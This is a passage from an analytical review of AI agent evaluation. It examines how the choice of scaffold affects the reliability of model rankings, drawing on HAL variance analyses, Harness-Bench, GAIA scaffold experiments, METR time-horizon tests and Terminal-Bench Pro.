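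Suppose that σ²_M is 1, σ²_IM is 1, σ²_MA is 0.5 and σ²_e is 3.29. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the denominator is 1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066, and reliability is 0.63. Unlimited tasks in that scaffold would raise reliability only to 1/1.5, or 0.67. Running the 50 tasks in three scaffolds, for a total of 150 rollouts per model, would raise it to 0.83. Using those rollouts on 150 different tasks in one scaffold would raise it only to 0.65.

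Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which estimates how closely two scaffolds would agree if the same models attempted the same tasks in both:

R_scaffolds = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n_i)

The task×model term has moved into the numerator because both scaffolds use the same tasks. If those tasks happen to favor a model, they favor it under both scaffolds, which helps the two rankings agree. In the example, inter-scaffold reliability with 50 tasks is 0.64. If the models' abilities follow a bell curve, a reliability of r corresponds to a Kendall's tau of (2/π) × arcsin(r). A reliability of 0.64 therefore gives a tau of about 0.44, which means 72% of the pairs of models would keep their order.

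In a ranking of complete systems, the scaffold's variance counts as signal:

R_system = S / (S + (σ²_IM + σ²_IA + σ²_e)/n_i), where S = σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA

If the example also includes a scaffold variance of 0.5 and a task×scaffold variance of 1, S is 2, and the reliability for systems with 50 tasks is 0.95. For models, the same results give a reliability of only 0.63.

### What the HAL data gave

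On GAIA, consistent differences between models account for 4.2% of the variance, and model×scaffold effects account for 7.9%. With 165 tasks and one scaffold, the task×model and residual terms together add only about 0.2 percentage points. Reliability for models is therefore 4.2 / (4.2 + 7.9 + 0.2), or about 0.34. For systems, the numerator also includes the model×scaffold effects and the scaffold's own 19.4%, so reliability is (4.2 + 7.9 + 19.4) / (4.2 + 7.9 + 19.4 + 0.2), or about 0.99.

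These calculations use average variances, so they differ slightly from the published reliabilities, which are medians:

| Benchmark | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
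| USACO | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The figures range from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding tasks would barely raise the figures for models. The largest possible gain is 0.097, on TAU-bench, and Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, could gain only 0.005.

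The paper says that the limit on the gain from more tasks applies "under the observed scaffold coverage", but the published variances reproduce the figures for models only if n_a is 1, so those figures describe a test in which every model runs in a single scaffold. On GAIA, two scaffolds would raise reliability from about 0.34 to 0.51. Based on the medians in the table, reaching 0.8 with unlimited tasks would need about nine scaffolds on GAIA and about 22 on Online Mind2Web.

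### The two papers' results side by side

Five HAL benchmarks have both a leave-one-scaffold-out correlation and an inter-scaffold reliability. The middle column gives Ndzomga's correlation with the 30–70% rule. The last column gives the reliability from Hardy and colleagues' full table, which reports averages of the plausible values, whereas their headline figures of 0.151 and 0.852 are medians.

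| Benchmark | Chosen tasks against all tasks, same scaffold | One scaffold against another |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| GAIA | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Ndzomga's figure barely changes from benchmark to benchmark, while the agreement between scaffolds varies by a factor of four. On Online Mind2Web, a third of the tasks is enough to recover the ranking of agents within one scaffold, but that ranking barely predicts the ranking in the other.

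Hardy and colleagues also got a result much like Ndzomga's from their own data. They drew random sets of 15 tasks per benchmark, 500 times over, and compared each resulting ranking of models with the ranking from all the tasks. The average Spearman correlation was 0.93. This test also left the scaffolds as they were. (Even so, models moved by four places on average, and the leader stayed the same in 83% of the draws.)

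The two papers agree about scores. Ndzomga measured the accuracy of predicted scores with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time and 0.65 when holding out a whole scaffold. It was negative on Online Mind2Web. Hardy and colleagues found that numerical scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several. A main effect of the scaffold, meaning a shift of the same size in every model's score, would produce this pattern.

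### How firm the estimates are

Most of the nine benchmarks have two scaffolds and none has more than three, which is very little evidence about scaffolds in general. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. These two benchmarks probably differ, but the data are too limited to rank the seven between them reliably.

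Some of the estimates have almost no direct evidence behind them. The USACO data contain 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and at least two are needed to see whether a ranking changes. Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances with several methods. For USACO, the estimates from one method imply a reliability of 0.98 for models, and those from another imply 0. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models ran in both scaffolds, although the HAL paper reported twelve such comparisons. The analysis therefore omits most of the large losses that OpenAI's models had with the generalist scaffold.

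The low values for GAIA and Online Mind2Web are better supported, because 13 models ran in both scaffolds on GAIA and 10 did on Online Mind2Web. Four of the methods imply reliabilities between 0.32 and 0.34 on GAIA and roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on Online Mind2Web. The headline inter-scaffold figure for Online Mind2Web, 0.151, corresponds to a tau of about 0.10, close to the 0.07 from counting pairs directly.

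*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety tests and estimated a reliability of 0.251. The sample was only five models, and the interval, from 0 to 0.879, is too wide to establish whether reliability is low or high.

The analysis can't isolate reasoning effort either. Hardy and colleagues treat each effort level as a separate model, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two of the 54 models. Any effect of effort is therefore counted as a difference between models, which the analysis treats as signal. Two effort levels of one model probably also respond similarly to a scaffold, so the data contain less independent evidence than 54 distinct models would provide.

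### A third estimate

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds on HAL more simply. Using the published accuracy of 18 models, they calculated how closely the model rankings correlated between each pair of scaffolds on the same benchmark. Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance.

On GAIA they found a tau of 0.17, so a pair of models had a 58% chance of keeping its order. Hardy and colleagues' average for GAIA, 0.33, corresponds to a tau of about 0.22. The analyses also agree on SciCode, where rankings largely carried over in both. These similar results are some reassurance that the low correlation on GAIA isn't just an artifact of the complicated statistical model.

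The two analyses seem to disagree about CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues found that it had the highest inter-scaffold reliability in their analysis, but Gundlach and colleagues found a clearly negative correlation between models' scores in CORE-Agent and Claude Code. This is probably because Hardy and colleagues' formula gives one figure for all the scaffolds on a benchmark. Only a few Claude models ran in Claude Code, so most of the evidence comes from CORE-Agent and the generalist scaffold, which agree fairly well. The negative correlation is also weak evidence. At default effort, the four Claude models with scores in both scaffolds give a tau of 0, with three pairs keeping their order and three reversing. Where a model had both a default and a high-effort run, Gundlach and colleagues kept the more accurate one, and with four models that choice could be enough to make the result negative.

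Gundlach and colleagues write in the main text that rankings changed substantially on most benchmarks, but in the appendix that most pairs of scaffolds preserved the ranking moderately well. A rank correlation (tau) of 0.4 or 0.5 would fit both descriptions, since it means that a quarter or more of the pairs of models switch order.

Their best-known claim, that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, has little bearing on rankings. They began with a regression that predicted performance from cost and benchmark, then added either the models or the scaffolds and checked which improved the fit more. This measures a scaffold's main effect, which is the same for every model and so can't reorder them. The comparison may also favour scaffolds. Stronger models tend to cost more, so including cost already accounts for some of the differences between models. In their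 pooled analysis, Hardy and colleagues couldn't determine whether models or scaffolds had the larger overall effect, and put the probability at about 50% each way.

Interactions between models and scaffolds matter more for rankings, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they were common. Changing the scaffold had mixed effects across models (as on GAIA) about as often as it helped every model (as on ScienceAgentBench).

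### Ten models in seven scaffolds

HAL has no results for most models in most scaffolds, which makes all three analyses harder. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in each of seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each of the 70 combinations attempted 274 office, software and similar tasks once and could earn partial credit. The averages and ranks below are calculated from those scores.

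| Model | Average score over seven scaffolds | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 2 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 2 | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 8 | 10 |

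Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds, and Gemma and Qwen took the bottom two places in six. The order of the other seven models varied widely from scaffold to scaffold. Averaged over all pairs of scaffolds, tau is 0.49 for all ten models and 0.02 for those seven.

The tasks and scaffolds are the same in both calculations. Agreement disappears because the seven models are within 2 points of one another on average. In Hardy and colleagues' terms, σ²_M has shrunk while the error terms have stayed much the same. Leaving out the extreme models after seeing the results makes the contrast somewhat sharper than it would be in a new sample. A benchmark may rank a wide range of models reliably but not a group with similar scores, so its reliability needs to be estimated again whenever the set of models changes. Hardy and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures.

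Luck probably accounts for much of the movement in the middle of the rankings, since the standard error of a score near 67 on 274 tasks could be as large as 2.8 points. To test whether matching scaffolds to models helps, Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tried it on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points, though the share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Many of the apparent advantages of particular pairings were therefore too small or too unstable to raise average scores on new tasks. A few gaps between scaffolds were much larger. Kimi-K3 scored 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode, and Qwen scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode.

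### Pooling benchmarks

Someone who wants to know which model is the best general agent can use several benchmarks, so Hardy and colleagues fitted a second statistical model to all nine at once. It includes two more sources of error: some AI models do better on certain benchmarks (variance σ²_BM), and some do better with certain scaffolds on certain benchmarks (σ²_BMA). With n_b benchmarks, these add σ²_BM/n_b and σ²_BMA/(n_b × n_a) to the denominator of the reliability formula.

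Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This helps because a model's special strengths on different benchmarks tend to cancel out. A smaller analysis of another collection, the Harbor Index, showed the same general pattern.

Most of the remaining error comes from the scaffolds. In the published estimates, the variance between models (σ²_M) is about 0.61 and the general model×scaffold variance is 0.13. Even with unlimited benchmarks, the maximum reliability of a test with one scaffold would be 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.13), or 0.82. Three scaffolds would raise the maximum to 0.93. The 0.13 estimate is uncertain because 11 of HAL's 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the data rarely include the same model and scaffold on different benchmarks.

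Pooling also saves money because each benchmark needs fewer tasks. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that a balanced selection would be about as reliable for $19,000, and that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, a saving of 83%. Those dollar amounts come from the leaderboard's listed costs, and the HAL team has found that some of these are double the true cost.

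### Agreement with other benchmarks

A reliable ranking should also predict how models do on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared two rankings of the HAL models with four outside benchmarks. One ranking used each model's plain average score. The other used a pooled statistical model's estimate of each AI model's lasting ability, after adjusting for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. Where an outside benchmark overlapped with one of HAL's, they removed HAL's version first. The table gives Kendall's tau for these comparisons.

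| Outside benchmark | Models in common | Plain average | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The adjusted estimate agreed better in every comparison, with an average tau of 0.79 against 0.46 for the plain average. But three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models. The τ²-bench comparison has six, which make 15 pairs. The plain average put 10 of those pairs in the right order, and the adjusted estimate 14. The 95% interval for the plain average's tau on τ²-bench runs from −0.52 to 0.85. In every comparison, the interval for the difference between the two methods includes zero.

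The improvement in agreement may come from correcting for benchmark difficulty rather than from handling scaffolds better. Only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, so a plain average partly reflects whether a model happened to run on easy or hard benchmarks.

A highly reliable ranking can still be wrong. Removing CORE-Bench Hard weakened the pooled ranking more than removing any other benchmark, and Hardy and colleagues traced most of the benchmark's influence to the CORE-Agent scaffold, which separates models more sharply than any other scaffold. But CORE-Agent also hid Claude Opus 4.5's large lead over Opus 4.1.

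## Changing only the scaffold: GAIA, METR's time horizons and Terminal-Bench Pro

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has too many gaps to fully isolate a scaffold's effect, but other researchers have swapped scaffolds while keeping the models and tasks the same. In one experiment the swap changed a model's score by 28 points, and in another it made no detectable difference.

### Three ways to run a model on GAIA

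GAIA, one of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, consists of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2. Each model attempted every question three times in each scaffold. Starace pre-registered the experiment, publishing the design and predictions before collecting the data.

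The baseline was ReAct, the loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls until the model gives an answer.

In planner-actor-rater, one model plays three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps but may not use tools or answer the question. The actor follows the list, using tools, and submits an answer. The rater decides whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If not, it gives a reason, and the planner revises the list for another round.

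Planner-then-executor is simpler. The model writes a detailed plan without using tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. No later step checks the answer.

The pre-registration called for reasoning to be on, but Starace left the option unset to control costs and describes reasoning as off for all five models. For some newer models, an unset option means the provider's default level, so some of the five may have reasoned anyway. If reasoning was off, the planning scaffolds may have helped more than they would have with it on, because they make the model reason before it acts.

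A technical fault also affected the Claude models. Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs call its models) sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library couldn't process, and the attempt ended. This happened in 314 attempts, all of them in the two planning scaffolds. Starace reports scores both with these attempts left out and with them counted as wrong. The scores below leave them out:

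| Level and scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, ReAct | 81.1% | 78.6% | 83.0% | 66.0% | 45.9% |
| Level 1, planner-actor-rater | 84.3% | 83.0% | 80.7% | 78.9% | 48.3% |
| Level 1, planner-executor | 84.9% | 84.3% | 83.6% | 79.5% | 23.4% |
| Level 2, ReAct | 76.4% | 69.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 31.4% |
| Level 2, planner-actor-rater | 77.9% | 75.2% | 83.7% | 74.4% | 50.7% |
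| Level 2, planner-executor | 82.2% | 86.0% | 82.4% | 71.0% | 24.5% |

Opus 4.7 has the largest gap between scaffolds. At Level 2, it scored 28 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct (95% interval 21 to 36). If the faulty attempts count as wrong, the gap is 14 points.

### The order of the five models

The scores give these rankings, from first to last:

| Level and scaffold | Faulty attempts left out | Faulty attempts counted as wrong |
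|---|---|---|
| Level 1, ReAct | Opus, GPT, Gemini, Sonnet, Haiku | same |
| Level 1, planner-actor-rater | GPT, Gemini, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | same |
| Level 1, planner-executor | GPT, Gemini, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | GPT, Gemini, Sonnet, Opus, Haiku |
| Level 2, ReAct | GPT, Gemini, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | same |
| Level 2, planner-actor-rater | Opus, GPT, Gemini, Sonnet, Haiku | GPT, Gemini, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku |
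| Level 2, planner-executor | Gemini, Opus, GPT, Sonnet, Haiku | Gemini, GPT, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku |

Haiku is always last and Sonnet is fourth in all but one case, so nearly all the changes in rank are among the top three. With the faulty attempts left out, a different model leads Level 2 on each scaffold, and Kendall's tau between any two of the three Level 2 rankings is 0.6.

Opus's first place at Level 2 is the least secure. Opus lost 43 attempts to the fault in planner-actor-rater, and it leads GPT-5.5 only if it would have got at least 22 of them right. That is far from certain, because the fault tended to occur after the software had dropped earlier web addresses from a long conversation, and long conversations often come from hard questions. Comparing only first attempts would avoid most of this problem, since the fault affected just five of them.

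Neither Gemini's first place with planner-executor nor GPT-5.5's with ReAct depends on the fault. Opus would only have tied with Gemini even if it had solved all 53 planner-executor attempts it lost to the fault, and no ReAct attempt hit the fault. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 7 points with ReAct and trailed it by 4 with planner-executor. Each gap could be chance, but the shift between them, about 11 points, is roughly twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence that the scaffold affects which of these two models does better.

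### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Starace tested whether changing the scaffold affects some AI models more than others. The test compares a statistical model in which the change shifts the log-odds of a right answer equally for all five AI models with one in which the shift can differ for each. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the second fits, was 83 with the faulty attempts counted as wrong and 122 with them left out. If the scaffold affected all five equally, the statistic would average 8 and exceed 15.5 only one time in 20.

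The analysis accounts for some questions being harder than others, but it otherwise treats a model's three attempts at a question as independent, which inflates the statistic because they aren't. Dividing 83 by three, as if the second and third attempts added no information, leaves about 28, which is still strong evidence of an interaction.

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. This was true at Level 1, where the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding faulty attempts, was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 to 6 for the other three. The prediction failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap at 28 points, followed by Haiku at 26, Sonnet at 22, Gemini at 17 and GPT-5.5 at 6. Starace concludes that better models won't necessarily be less sensitive to their scaffolds.

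However, the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. Starace used the version that came with the testing software unchanged. It gave the model a web browser to operate page by page, and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, which used the provider's own search service where there was one. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Planner-actor-rater and planner-executor had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. These are the changes at Level 2, in points, with the faulty attempts left out:

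| Model | From ReAct to planner-actor-rater (tools also change) | From planner-actor-rater to planner-executor (same tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +27.9 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +22.1 | −3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.3 | −26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.8 | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.6 | +4.3 |

With the same tools, Opus's score barely changes, while Haiku, the weakest model, loses 26 points. Haiku also loses 25 points at Level 1, where no other model changes by more than 3 points. The original prediction fits this comparison better than the full data, though Gemini's 11-point gain doesn't fit it well. According to *Finding the Right Fit*, weaker models were also more sensitive to the scaffold in the Harness-Bench experiment.

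The cleaner comparison still shows an interaction. Haiku's score falls and Gemini's rises, and the two changes differ by 37 points, about six standard errors. Starace doesn't explain Haiku's loss. Haiku may need the rater, which can send an answer back if it is wrong or badly formatted. Haiku is last in both scaffolds, so even this large interaction doesn't change its rank.

GPT-5.5's scores may not depend on the scaffold. Starace notes that the 95% intervals for the gaps between its best and worst scores just exclude zero, but the gap between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative, so its interval would tend to sit above zero even if the scaffolds were equally good. No direct comparison between two scaffolds showed a statistically significant difference for GPT-5.5.

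Starace also predicted that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2, but it clearly did so only for Claude models, for which the difference in tools may also matter most. Another prediction was that planner-executor would help with questions that include a document. There were only 16 such questions, and no model showed the expected advantage once Starace excluded the faulty attempts.

The scaffold also affected costs. At Level 2, a correct answer from Gemini cost $0.23 with planner-executor and $0.49 with ReAct, and Gemini was also more accurate with planner-executor. Haiku had the lowest price per token of the five models, but with ReAct at Level 1 it used more tokens than Opus and was wrong more often, so its correct answers cost $0.40 each, compared with $0.24 for Opus. Starace calculated these costs from logs rather than bills, so they are approximate.

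### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, reports results as time horizons rather than pass rates. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes to complete the task, not the time the agent spends on it.

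To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and records how long they take, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

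METR usually runs models in ReAct or in its own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Only the top-rated action goes ahead. (Starace based planner-actor-rater loosely on Triframe, but its rater judges a finished answer.)

Some readers suspected that these general scaffolds held models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

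METR estimated the role of chance with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the existing results and recalculating the horizons. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the scaffolds were equally good. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex was worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

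The test could have missed a fairly large difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Opus 4.5's horizon in the standard scaffold at 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729) and GPT-5's at 214 minutes (117 to 480). METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March, so its current figures differ. If two estimates this uncertain were independent, one horizon would have to be nearly three times the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The scaffolds were run on the same tasks, which lowers that threshold by an unknown amount.

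METR also checked whether the test was unfair to the companies' scaffolds. It read transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the standard scaffold, and rescored some runs that had failed only because of stray spaces or line breaks. It didn't describe a similar search for errors in the other direction, so this check could only have helped Claude Code and Codex. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

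The transcripts suggest one reason the commercial products did no better. These products are mostly designed for people who check in on the agent as it works, but METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished every step of a plan and submitted a poor solution rather than starting again.

METR compared Claude Code and Codex with the standard scaffold that seemed to suit each model. It picks that scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, and its early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

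Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon than GPT-5 in METR's scaffolds, and nothing in the comparison suggests that GPT-5 would have come out ahead if each model had run in its own company's product. But METR didn't run either model in the other company's scaffold, and with only two models, there was only one pair whose order could change.

A software change gave METR a second comparison with more models. It moved from its own testing platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both:

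| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

In paired tests across the tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The order of the five models stayed the same because their horizons range from minutes to hours, and the scaffold's effect differed only moderately between models.

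### Terminal-Bench Pro: similar scores, different bills

Terminal-Bench Pro consists of command-line tasks, such as building software from source or repairing a broken installation. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 of these tasks. Each model-scaffold combination attempted each task once.

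| Scaffold | Qwen pass rate | MiniMax pass rate | Qwen tokens per solved task | MiniMax tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points. Qwen led in all three scaffolds, by 10 points in Goose and 4 in the other two. With only 50 tasks, any of these leads could be due to chance.

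MiniMax's scores in Goose and OpenCode differ by 8 points, the largest gap between scaffolds, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. Although the gaps in the table are small, the real effects could therefore be as large as some of those on GAIA. The paper's table of failures lists fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply (17 instead of 19 for MiniMax in Goose, for example), probably because it sorts runs by error message before checking whether they passed.

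Vats and Golev also made the scaffolds more alike than they would normally be. All three received nearly the same instructions, including a shared playbook with advice on debugging and testing. The remaining differences were mostly in their tools, how they loaded background material and their rules for retrying. If prompts account for much of the usual difference between scaffolds, this experiment would not measure that effect.

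The scaffolds differ far more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, although it took only slightly more turns. Vats and Golev therefore recommend ranking model-scaffold pairs and reporting cost and delay alongside the pass rate.

The figure of 40 may be too high, because the scaffolds report tokens differently. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK count the prompt, the output and any text the provider has stored from earlier turns, while Goose reports only a single total. For Qwen, that total is about 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 in OpenCode. An agent normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, so 750 looks too low for a full count. Vats and Golev argue that the ratio holds because it uses totals, but they also list accounting differences as a possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK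 count tokens the same way, and the ratio between them is 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and each scaffold's pattern was similar for both models. Goose most often stopped without finishing. OpenHands-SDK sometimes reported success on work that failed the tests, or used up its 40 turns. OpenCode had no turn limit and more often ran out of time. Two scaffolds with the same pass rate can therefore cause different problems for a user.

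### A rerun on tau-bench

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested models on 15 tau-bench tasks, using the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Three models did worse with ReAct than with plain tool-calling. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for first place in one scaffold and came last in another. With so few tasks, chance can easily look like a scaffold effect.

The researchers then repeated one cell of the experiment, Sonnet with plain tool-calling, without changing anything. Its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% because two of the 15 tasks went from fail to pass. A 13-point change from repetition alone is about as large as many of the differences between scaffolds. The researchers present the results as rough estimates, and none of their tests between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant. (One of the four scaffolds is also the few-shot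 agent whose examples leaked test answers in the airline version of the benchmark.)

### Why the experiments disagree

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. Fifteen tasks are too few to separate a scaffold effect from luck, and 50 are too few to rule out a 15-point gap. But chance can't account for all of it, because the 28-point gap on GAIA is far larger than its margin of error, and one much larger experiment found only small effects.

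*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran that experiment with three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold figure measures only the average effect across models, and there was some sign that the effect depends on the model, because Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two. A 28-point gap would have been unmistakable with this many tasks.

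Token use also differed less between scaffolds than in Vats and Golev's experiment. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

Tool access is probably a large part of the explanation. A model with a working command line can do almost anything a programming task requires. One scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* offered only a command line, and two of the three models did about as well with it as with scaffolds that had special tools for reading, searching and editing. GAIA's questions depend on finding information on the web, and a page-by-page browser and a search service are very different tools for doing that.

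The GAIA results fit this explanation. Opus scored about the same in the two planning scaffolds, which shared their tools, and much worse in ReAct. But those two scaffolds also shared a planning step that ReAct lacks, so the higher scores could have come from planning.

Evidence from machine-learning engineering makes planning the less likely cause. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that splitting this work between a planner and an executor helped capable models little and often made their results worse. The paper suggests that developers now train models inside agent loops, so the models already plan and correct themselves. This argument may not fully apply to GAIA, where the models apparently ran without reasoning. Rerunning ReAct with the search tool and text editor would settle whether planning was the cause.

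Task difficulty also influences how much the scaffold matters, at least on GAIA. At Level 1 the three strongest models scored about 80% in every scaffold, which left little room for differences, but at Level 2 the scores were further apart. Harder questions also took more tool calls, so a poor tool would lower scores more. Difficulty alone can't explain the scaffold's effect, though, because METR's suite includes tasks that take human experts more than eight hours, and METR found no clear effect from changing the scaffold.

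The quality of the scaffolds better explains METR's result. METR selects a scaffold for each model and fixes faults on practice tasks before the main test, whereas Starace used the ReAct baseline unmodified. Two well-chosen scaffolds may both let a model perform close to its best, while a poorly matched one can greatly lower its score. In an extreme case from *DCAS* (2026), a small open model solved only 8.4% of programming tasks in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read the model's tool-call format. Most of the model's attempts contained no usable action.

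That model's developers had trained it for a different scaffold, and of the possible explanations, training bears most directly on rankings. *DCAS* tested four such models in four scaffolds, and each did worse in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained with. The researchers also ran the original models, before this training, through the same scaffolds and concluded that the training had caused the uneven results.

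*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives an example in which a ranking could depend on the scaffold. The coding model KAT-Coder outscored the model it was built from by 3.4 points in Claude Code, the scaffold KAT-Coder's developers use to report results, but scored 0.4 points lower than that model in OpenHands SDK. Both differences are small, so they suggest only that an improvement in one scaffold may not appear in another.

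Large developers' models may also depend on their own scaffolds, but the evidence is mixed. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which asks agents to train small language models, found that the companies' own scaffolds consistently beat OpenCode with the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in a minimal scaffold on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, although different teams may have submitted those results under different conditions. On EVMBench, by contrast, OpenCode did slightly better than the companies' scaffolds in most comparisons.

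METR tested GPT-5 in Codex rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for that scaffold, so its experiment doesn't rule out an advantage from training a model for a particular scaffold. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. An improvement well short of double could still change which model ranks first.

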